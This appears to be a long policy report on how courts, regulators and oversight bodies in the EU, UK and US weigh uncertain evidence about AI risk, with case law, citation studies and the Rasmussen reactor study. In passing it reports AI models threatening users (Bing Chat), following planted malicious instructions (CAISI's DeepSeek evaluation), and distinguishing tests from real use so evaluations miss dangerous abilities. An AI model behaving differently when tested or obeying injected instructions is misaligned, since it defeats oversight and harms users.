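A company that receives a Commission decision has two months, plus a small extension for distance, to ask the General Court to annul it. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't suspend the decision. To get a suspension, the company must separately persuade a judge that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court rules. The judges can change the amount of any fine the Commission has imposed. A company designated below the threshold can also ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new, detailed reasons.

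The 10²⁵ threshold itself is harder to challenge, because the legislature wrote it and it applies to every developer. Afton faced the same problem and had to raise its objections through a British court, which referred them to the EU Court of Justice. An AI company could instead argue that the threshold is invalid when it challenges a decision applying the threshold to one of its models.

No AI provider is known to have brought such a case. The General Court usually takes well over a year to decide one, so a judgment is unlikely before 2028.

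### An impact assessment that came too early

The Commission published its impact assessment with the proposed Act in April 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that reviews such assessments, had rejected the first version after a meeting in December 2020. It criticized the cost estimates and the account of the policy options, among other things. It accepted a heavily revised version in March 2021, with reservations.

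The assessment was most precise about costs. It estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the price. For each proposed high-risk use, the Commission listed possible harms and its sources, such as research on biased software, but it gave no comparable figure for the harm the Act would prevent.

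None of this covered general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal did not regulate as a category. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a position that would have postponed detailed rules for such systems until the Commission consulted and carried out an impact assessment. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk category and its compute threshold without a new Commission impact assessment.

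After *Afton*, this is unlikely to make the rules invalid. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), a case about a firearms law, the Court of Justice accepted that lawmakers can sometimes do without an impact assessment if they have enough other information. Parliament and the Council would have to show what they knew about general-purpose models in 2023. They could cite published test results and expert warnings, but the connection between 10²⁵ operations and any particular harm would remain the weakest part of their case.

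### British judges and disputed models

A UK court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for weak evidence. It can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but the Act remains in force. Courts can set aside ministers' regulations and regulators' decisions, usually because they were unlawful, unfair or irrational.

A decision is irrational if it falls outside the range a reasonable official could reach, or if the reasoning contains a serious flaw, such as an important step with no evidence behind it or a bad methodological error. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the government had cut the fees that defence lawyers receive for reading large quantities of prosecution papers, relying on an estimate of how much an earlier court ruling had raised the cost. The High Court set the cut aside because the statistical analysis was flawed and the government had not disclosed it during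 the consultation.

*R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016) is more favourable to officials. Mr Mott caught salmon in basket traps in the Severn estuary. The Environment Agency estimated how many of his fish were heading for the River Wye, where stocks were at risk, and cut his permitted catch from about 600 a year to 30 or fewer. Experts disputed the agency's method, and a High Court judge found the decision irrational. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, holding that judges should give a specialist agency extra latitude on scientific questions, particularly predictions, and should not decide which expert was right.

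The Environment Agency still had to compensate Mr Mott. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the agency had breached his right to property by making his fishing right almost worthless without properly considering the effect on him. An AI developer could therefore lose a challenge to a risk model and still win compensation, though probably only if a restriction destroyed nearly all the value of something it owned.

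Critics can also demand access to the model. In *R (Eisai) v NICE* (2008), the body that advises the health service on medicines had used a spreadsheet to judge whether Alzheimer's drugs were worth their cost. It gave the manufacturer a version it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that a fair consultation required a working copy, because the company needed to test how changing the assumptions affected the results. A regulator consulting on a rule based on something like the ransomware model would have to expect the same demand.

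The UK government's standards for models are in the Aqua Book, which the Treasury issued in 2015. It followed the transport department's decision in 2012 to cancel a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line because of errors in its modelling. Under the Aqua Book, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, robust and open about uncertainty. Someone other than the analyst should check it, more thoroughly when more depends on the result.

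The ransomware model would fall short on robustness, because its simulated experts sometimes gave inconsistent estimates. The Aqua Book is guidance, not law, so a department that ignores it does not automatically lose in court. But a missing check could help a challenger show the kind of methodological error that defeated the Lord Chancellor.

None of this has yet affected frontier AI, because the United Kingdom has no statute on it. In July 2024 the government promised to work towards legislation on the most powerful models. As of September 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and existing regulators were applying general law on matters such as data protection, medicines and competition. The Environment Act 2021 requires ministers to take account of precaution in environmental policy, but Parliament has not imposed a similar duty for AI policy.

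### Who bears the burden when the science is unsettled?

Suppose a regulator wants to delay the release of an AI model. One careful study finds that the model helps beginners make a dangerous pathogen, and an equally careful study finds no effect.

In the United States, the agency could probably rely on the worrying study under a statute that uses the word "endanger", but not under one that uses "likely". If the delay restricted speech because of its content, the uncertainty would count against the government.

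In the EU, a serious but unresolved risk to health is normally enough to justify action. The Commission would have to address both studies, compare the consequences of acting and waiting, and choose a proportionate measure. Most of the remaining doubt would then count against the company. The company would be at a further disadvantage if its model had crossed the compute threshold, because the Commission would not first have to prove that the model belonged in the systemic-risk category.

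A British regulator with the necessary powers would probably win too, but for a different reason. Judges would let the regulator choose between the studies unless the company could show a serious flaw in the regulator's reasoning. The law would not favour caution, and the same deference would protect a regulator that believed the reassuring study and allowed the release. No British regulator currently has a general power to delay a frontier model, so the government would have to persuade the developer to wait.

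## Who supplies the evidence, and who checks it outside the courts?

Companies, universities, advocacy groups and official testing bodies supply much of the evidence that US agencies receive about AI risk. Judges examine how an agency used that evidence only if somebody sues, and they hardly examine it at all when the rule is an export control. The White House, Congress, Congress's auditors and the agency's own inspector general can all question a risk estimate without a lawsuit, but only the White House can stop a rule on its own.

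### What commenters send to agencies

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in public comments on US federal AI policy. They collected 40 dockets from 10 agencies, each docket being the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. They kept only dockets that were mainly about AI and that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664.

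A language model then extracted the sentences that cited a source, along with the source. Tran and colleagues checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and used a statistical model to compare commenters, adjusting for comment length.

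A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited more than twice as many sources overall and about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited legal texts more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour between firms and the associations that represent them. The last column of the table covers preprints, papers that researchers post online before other specialists review them.

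| Commenter | Citations at equal length (business = 1) | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research in preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Businesses | 1 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
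| Universities | 2.4 | 40.3% | 38.5% |

Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but the paper's figures show that universities do. Businesses stand out because most of their own research that they cited had not been peer reviewed. That comparison rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

Counting websites and other sources as well as research, 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. An organisation's sector is therefore a poor guide to whether its comment offers independent evidence, and officials should look at its citation habits instead.

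Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues find little evidence that public comments alone have this effect, but their design is a weak test because comparing comments at equal length removes the advantage of volume. Businesses also submitted the most comments of any group, 709. The study treats a company that describes its own unpublished tests without a citation as supplying no evidence, even if those tests are the most relevant evidence in the docket and the hardest to check.

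The study can't show whether any of this evidence influenced a rule. Tran and colleagues did not examine why a commenter cited a source, and many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. The earlier research they summarise, on other subjects, is mixed. Several studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, covering 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Its explanation is that agencies cite comments they reject to build a record that will hold up in court.

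### Research that nobody has reviewed yet

Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations in the comments. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. After accounting for differences between individual organisations, Tran and colleagues found that no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another.

Academic articles on AI policy have also come to cite preprints more often. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, searched a database of journal articles for the words "AI" and "policy". The share of US articles that cited at least one preprint rose from 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024. Between 2015 and 2023, the share rose from 5% to 41% in Europe and from zero to 45% in South Korea.

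Suh and colleagues link the American rise to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. But the largest one-year jump in their figures, from 8% to 31%, came in 2018, before either event. Their search probably also picked up technical papers, because a "policy" in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Tran and colleagues compare their figure with a follow-up that they say covers AI policy documents. The original study explicitly excluded official documents, so the follow-up may also describe academic articles.

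US law does not forbid an agency to rely on a preprint. But OMB's peer-review bulletin covers influential findings, so an agency that uses a preprint may have to arrange the peer review that a journal would otherwise have done. Waiting for a journal, however, may mean relying on a study of AI models that companies have since replaced, because journal review usually takes six months to two years, according to Suh and colleagues.

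### Two parties, two sets of studies

Legislators choose their own sources, and the two US parties rarely choose the same ones. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced the scientific papers that congressional committees and 121 ideological think tanks cited between 1995 and 2021. Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 12% to 13% expected if party had made no difference. The expected share is low because many papers were cited only once and so could not have been shared. Among papers with at least two citations in committee documents, the overlap was 31%, compared with 59% expected by chance.

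The parties hold hearings on different subjects, which explains some of the gap. To test how much, Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap. In one pair, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank wrote about the minimum wage and cited 62 papers between them, with only one in common. The left-leaning paper mostly cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the other cited work on lost jobs. Two congressional aides writing about the same AI bill could do likewise, one citing studies of misuse and the other studies of compliance costs. Each could cite sound research and still give legislators only part of the evidence.

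None of this research is about AI, but Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that computer science was among the fields where the papers cited by the two parties overlapped least, at about a fifth to a quarter of the expected rate. The papers that both parties cited tended to be older and more prominent, and fewer were preprints. Most research on AI risk is new and much of it is unreviewed, so it is less likely to be cited by both parties. However, the data end before ChatGPT's release, and the main frontier AI bill of 2026 had sponsors from both parties.

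### What the White House, auditors and Congress can demand

The White House regulatory office, OIRA, normally has 90 days to review a significant draft rule. Before deciding whether to return the draft, OIRA staff can ask the agency for the assumptions behind an estimate, the alternatives it considered and the effect of changing an uncertain input. After the rule is published, the executive order on regulatory review requires the agency to identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion, so outsiders can sometimes see what the reviewers questioned.

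OIRA answers to the president, which limits how independent it can be. It would have had difficulty rejecting the risk model behind the November 2026 rule on rented chips, for example, because the National Security Council, which helped to write the rule, is itself part of the White House. (The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has a similar problem, since it sits inside the Commission whose assessments it reviews.)

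The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent because it works for Congress and its head serves a single 15-year term. It can demand an agency's records and go to court if the agency refuses. It can't make the agency change its analysis, but the agency must tell Congress how it will respond to GAO's recommendations.

In December 2024 the GAO reviewed the AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for critical sectors, such as energy and water, under President Biden's 2023 executive order. All the assessments described ways of using AI in the sector, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure that combined the size of a harm with its probability. As a result, nobody could have used them to compare the danger in one sector with the danger in another. The GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve the guidance it gave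 the other agencies, and the department agreed.

Inspectors general work inside departments, where they have access to internal files and can subpoena documents, and they usually check procedure. In 2011 the EPA's inspector general examined the scientific summary behind the agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The inspector general concluded that the summary needed the strictest form of peer review under OMB's bulletin, and that the EPA's review fell short because the agency had not published the results and one of the 12 reviewers was its own employee. The inspector general took no position on the science. The EPA disagreed that the strict rules applied.

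An inspector general could run the same check on an official estimate of AI risk, perhaps after a company's correction request fails. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once in January 2025.

Congressional committees can subpoena records and question officials in public, including about export controls. The figure of nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers became public that way. According to Lau and colleagues, it comes from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026.

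The incoming Democratic majorities and allied groups plan to investigate chip exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It's unclear which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Hearings have no standard of evidence, and the members who run them pick the witnesses.

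### Government testers and the international report

An official who doesn't want to depend on a company's own tests can turn to a public testing body. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its US counterpart, inside the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and described their findings as preliminary.

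Neither body sells AI, so neither profits from a reassuring result. But both belong to government departments that also promote the AI industry, and neither has a general legal right to test a model. Developers grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it, so the testers might lose access to the next model after an unfavourable report. The EU's AI Office faces less of this pressure because it can demand access.

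In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI reported that agents built on one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Other testers can try to repeat CAISI's result, but Lutnick's claim also depends on how often attackers plant such instructions and what damage follows. His department controls chip exports to China, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

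The International AI Safety Report is broader and summarises other people's research. Governments commissioned it at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the edition published in early 2025. Its advisory panel included nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. The report does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. Its experts judge each source by its originality, impact and openness about its methods and limits. A legislator can cite the report to show that a danger is the subject of serious research. The report is less useful for settling how likely the danger is, because its main purpose is to gather evidence and note where scientists already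 agree.

### Proposals for a consensus body and official examiners

Bommasani, who also co-wrote the California Report, argues that no established process exists for reaching scientific agreement on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to run one, drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate the IPCC's experts, who debate until they reach reasoned agreement, without voting. If they can't agree, they report the uncertainty using standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and they may publish dissenting views. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts.

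Such a process would spare officials from having to choose between rival experts. A statement that 20 specialists disagree, with the range of their views and their reasons, is stronger evidence than a number from one specialist an official happened to call. Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry funds much of NeurIPS and sends many of its attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Speed may be the harder problem, because the IPCC has produced six main assessments in 37 years and AI systems change within months. Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts could fragment agreement, and the United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI since he wrote the paper.

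Other proposals would collect evidence directly from developers. ARI, an advocacy group that favours federal regulation, makes one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026). It would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test their models, and standing examiners would inspect their safety practices, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do at the largest banks. The tests could reveal that a model had crossed a danger threshold without any response from the company, and the examiners could find that the company had skipped a test.

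Under ARI's approach, private verifiers could eventually help check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let licensed private organisations make much of that decision. ARI would also allow emergency orders to halt a dangerous model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

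Examiners would see far more evidence than public commenters or judges do, but they would also have to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors. The Fed's review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

### How regulators withdrew a reactor risk summary

Nuclear regulators faced much of this in the 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked for an estimate of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study. No American power reactor had yet caused a public disaster, so his team could not calculate the odds from past disasters. Instead, they listed the ways an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, could lead to a melted core, assigned a probability to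 each step and multiplied the probabilities. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. The study was long and highly technical, and most of the attention went to its short Executive Summary. The summary stated that accidents at 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, about as often as meteorite strikes would. The comparison counted only early deaths and left out later cancers from radiation. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) recounts that people quoted the summary extensively to show that reactors were extremely safe.

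Critics objected to the study early. According to an NRC document, the EPA submitted comments urging the commission to control how its staff used the study and to quickly document any misuse by the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned on reactor safety, published a critical review in 1977. Representative Morris Udall, whose House committee had held hearings on the study, also pressed the commission. In July 1977 the commission appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The NRC wanted the group to clarify what the study had achieved and where it fell short, and to help the commission decide how to use risk assessment in regulation.

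The Lewis group, which reported in September 1978, thought the basic method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found that the Executive Summary described the main report poorly.

One difficulty was how to treat failures with a common cause. Suppose that each of two safety pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million. If a shared cause, such as a flood, always disables both, they fail together once in 1,000. Where Rasmussen's team couldn't tell, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here about one in 32,000. That number comes from a convention, not from evidence about how often the pumps fail together. AI modellers face the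 same problem when they multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack without knowing whether the steps are independent.

On 18 January 1979 the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary. It conceded that the peer review had been inadequate and no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) passed on the commission's instructions that staff send the Lewis report and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study, and attach both to any copies distributed later.

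The public did not notice that the withdrawal was partial. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) presented the whole study as discredited. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described the decision as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. The NRC told one correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn support for the study. That distinction was hard to explain after the summary had stood in for the study for more than three years.

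Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation, and about half the reactor's core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error as larger contributors to the risk. That ranking therefore proved more useful than the reassuring estimate of total risk that supporters of nuclear power had quoted. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, alongside its older engineering rules.

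## How strong should the evidence be before governments act?

After January 1979, US nuclear regulators had no reliable estimate of overall accident risk, but they still had to decide what to require of reactors. Governments now face the same problem with AI. Some people want them to wait until researchers have shown that AI adds to existing dangers, while others think that waiting for proof leaves too much power with the companies that hold the evidence. This debate over "evidence-based AI policy" is about what to do while evidence is limited, since almost nobody in it opposes using evidence.

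### The case for a high bar

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. That year Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047, partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements to criticise them.

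Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities on technical grounds. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government restricted the open release of AI models, for example, people would lose some of the models' benefits now to prevent a speculative harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

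Asking about marginal risk is sensible, and researchers can sometimes measure it, as they did in the trial of novices in a biology laboratory. But if a legislature required a new trial for each generation of models, it would always be regulating the previous generation.

The legitimacy argument also has a gap. A government that does nothing exposes people to a danger based on a contested belief that the danger is small. Defenders can answer that using state power needs more justification than leaving people alone. That is a good answer when people risk only themselves, but states have long restricted conduct that endangers others, such as drunk driving, before it causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor demand more justification for more burdensome policies, so their standard is much stricter for a ban than for a duty to report accidents.

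### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others. For example, subtle biases in how a language model describes people are harder to find than openly hostile statements about a group.

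A third problem is that a system can work well until it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful launches before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. They add that technology companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

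These points show that the evidence is skewed, but not how much, or always in which direction. The selection bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among people who study catastrophe would instead make the evidence overstate the risk. An official who accepts either argument has a reason to look for better evidence, but not to assume that the missing evidence would be alarming.

### Tobacco and climate change

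Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations that call for more evidence before strong action, and ask readers to guess the speakers. They want to show how such calls can serve an industry. One quotation comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues, and one from Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change in 1990. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company deny the dangers of smoking and later regretted it, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

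Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which 17 researchers said that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. Five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. The researchers later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

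Tobacco is an imperfect parallel for AI. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so by 1965 the industry was disputing a measured harm, whereas much of the argument about AI concerns harms that have not happened. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted damage before they could detect it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it.

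The tobacco and AI industries also behave differently in public. Tobacco companies denied the danger, whereas Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", AP reports. But an executive can warn about a danger and still resist rules. In September 2026 Musk and five other chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

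Finally, the parallels come from cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, but some warnings turn out to be overstated. In the 1970s some biologists feared that experiments combining DNA from different species might create dangerous organisms. The US National Institutes of Health imposed strict laboratory rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the experiments proved safer than feared. The early rules were probably too strict, but they did fairly little harm because officials could reverse them.

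### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules they draw the opposite conclusion, because these rules supply the missing understanding. They propose 15 goals, none of which requires a government to decide first which AI risks are real:

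- The government sets up an institute to study AI risks.
- Developers register their most advanced models and document the models' basic features and intended uses, the computing power behind them, their security measures and any shutdown procedures.
- Developers assess risks themselves, have outsiders assess them too, publish plans to reduce them and monitor models after release.
- Developers report incidents and label AI-generated content, and the law protects whistleblowers.
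- The public can read redacted versions of the documents, and courts can compare one developer's documents with its competitors'.

By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and partly met five more as of February 2025. The United States had fully met one, by having an AI institute. California and New York have since required some AI developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks.

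Documentation requirements matter because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers that an opposing lawyer can use their emails about a design flaw in court. But a requirement could backfire if a company tested less to have less to record. Comparing documents across companies is meant to expose such cuts, but this would fail if every company tested less.

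Other researchers take a middle position and argue that policy should both use evidence and speed up its production. The California Report's "evidence-generating policy" is one example. Supporters want governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, track harms after release and protect outside researchers, who risk losing their accounts or facing lawsuits if they try to break a model's safeguards. They borrow that last idea from cybersecurity, which already has legal protections for people who look for flaws in good faith.

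Casper and colleagues called the milestones in the 2024 article "unworkably vague", but these later proposals are specific and overlap heavily with their own 15 goals. Both sides would require strong evidence for strict limits on AI. They differ mainly in whether they worry more about rash laws or delay.

People can also disagree about what counts as strong evidence. Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, including theory and simulation. That definition could cover a published risk model but not a company's secret test.

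### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a report that governments commissioned in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave society exposed to harm.

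Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why waiting may not reliably bring better evidence, which weakens the case for it. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Developers keep much of what they know private. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers cannot afford independent replication. And a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival.

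The strength of the evidence varies by risk. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence that AI-generated media causes harm and that AI can identify software vulnerabilities. For dangers that depend on future systems, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy.

Some companies have already acted on evidence that falls far short of proof of harm. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A critic could answer that these companies were limiting their own products and bore much of the cost themselves, whereas a government would impose the cost on others.

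### Two ways of being wrong

The word "dilemma" makes the two errors sound equally bad, but their costs can be very different. Suppose officials do not know whether a danger is real. If it isn't, a rule against it wastes money and delays useful products. If it is, having no rule means suffering harm that the rule would have prevented. Acting is the better bet when the chance that the danger is real exceeds:

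minimum probability = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of waiting wrongly)

If a government wrongly waits to act, the loss is the harm the rule would have prevented minus what the rule would have cost. In an example with invented figures, the minimum strength of evidence needed to act rises steeply as measures become more burdensome.

| Measure | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of waiting wrongly | Minimum probability |
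|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $10 million | $490 million | 2% |
| Licensing | $1 billion | $4 billion | 20% |
| Ban | $9 billion | $6 billion | 60% |

The cost of regulating a danger that isn't real and the cost of failing to regulate one that is both depend on what can be reversed. The 20% minimum probability for licensing assumes that officials could lift the requirement after a year, that the rule would cost $1 billion, and that it would prevent $5 billion of harm if the danger is real. If the rule drove developers abroad for good and cost $3 billion, the net cost of failing to act on a real danger would fall to $2 billion and the minimum would rise to 60%. If the rule still cost $1 billion but the harm were permanent and came to $20 billion, the minimum would fall to 5%.

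The release of model weights is so contentious because a developer can't recall them once they are published. A government that delays publication can allow it later, so a short delay needs less evidence than a permanent ban. But officials may keep renewing a delay until it amounts to a ban. An expiry date would help, because supporters would have to produce new evidence to extend the rule.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar sliding standard for assessors who decide whether an AI system is fit for a particular use. The evidence they require would depend on how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether anyone could reverse it and what alternatives exist. The paper also warns against averaging everything into one risk score, which can hide a serious weakness. The formula above is open to that objection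 because it counts a dollar lost by a developer the same as a dollar lost by a victim and leaves out whether either agreed to the risk.

### Policies that work at every estimate

Officials can sometimes avoid choosing between risk estimates. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action is justified under every credible possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible".

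Suppose credible experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a $50 billion AI-assisted cyberattack range from 0.1% to 10%. The government could spend $100 million a year on fixing old software in hospitals and water companies, which would prevent $150 million in ordinary cybercrime and remove 2% of the risk of such an attack. Or it could adopt a licensing rule that costs $500 million a year and removes 20% of that risk.

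| Yearly chance of the attack | Net benefit of fixing software | Net benefit of licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $51 million | −$490 million |
| 10% | $150 million | $500 million |

Fixing software is worthwhile at both ends of the range of risk estimates, but licensing would do more than three times as much good at the high end. A government that adopted only measures that are worthwhile at every estimate would be poorly prepared if the pessimists were right. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this problem, asking whether policies should also have to help on balance if the risk is high.

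It could instead fix the software now and agree to introduce licensing if evidence raised the estimate above 5%, where the rule breaks even. People who disagree about the danger could then still agree on a response. Bengio and colleagues describe such "if-then commitments" in AI companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, called for halting development of a model at its highest risk level until safeguards met a set standard. But companies write these thresholds themselves, few outsiders check them, and most thresholds describe a capability without putting a number on the risk.

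### A graded scale

These arguments suggest a four-step scale from reporting duties to bans. No author has addressed all four steps, so several entries below are extrapolated from what authors have argued.

| Step | High bar (Casado, Narayanan and Kapoor) | Casper and colleagues | Middle position | Works at every estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Casado: marginal risk understood. Narayanan and Kapoor: low cost, some likely use | No proof of risk, since ignorance is the reason to act | Evidence that the public lacks important information | A benefit even if the risk is negligible |
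| Testing and audits | Evidence that AI adds to an existing danger | No proof of risk, but a record of methods and findings | A credible route to harm that tests could examine | Tests that also catch ordinary faults |
| Licensing | Demonstrated or well-measured marginal harm | Careful cost-benefit analysis and a competent regulator | A high evidentiary standard | Benefits above costs even at the lowest credible estimate |
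| Bans | Severe harm that lighter rules can't prevent | The same as for licensing, with stronger evidence | Strong evidence, ideally a threshold agreed in advance | Almost never justified |

The positions are close on the strictest rules, for which everyone wants strong evidence. They differ more on the lightest ones. Casado's wording would exclude even a reporting duty until researchers understood the marginal risk, which is hard to defend when reports are one way to learn about that risk. Casper and colleagues address the objection that reporting starts a slippery slope to heavier rules. They reply that if reports lead to stricter laws, it will be because the information persuaded legislators.

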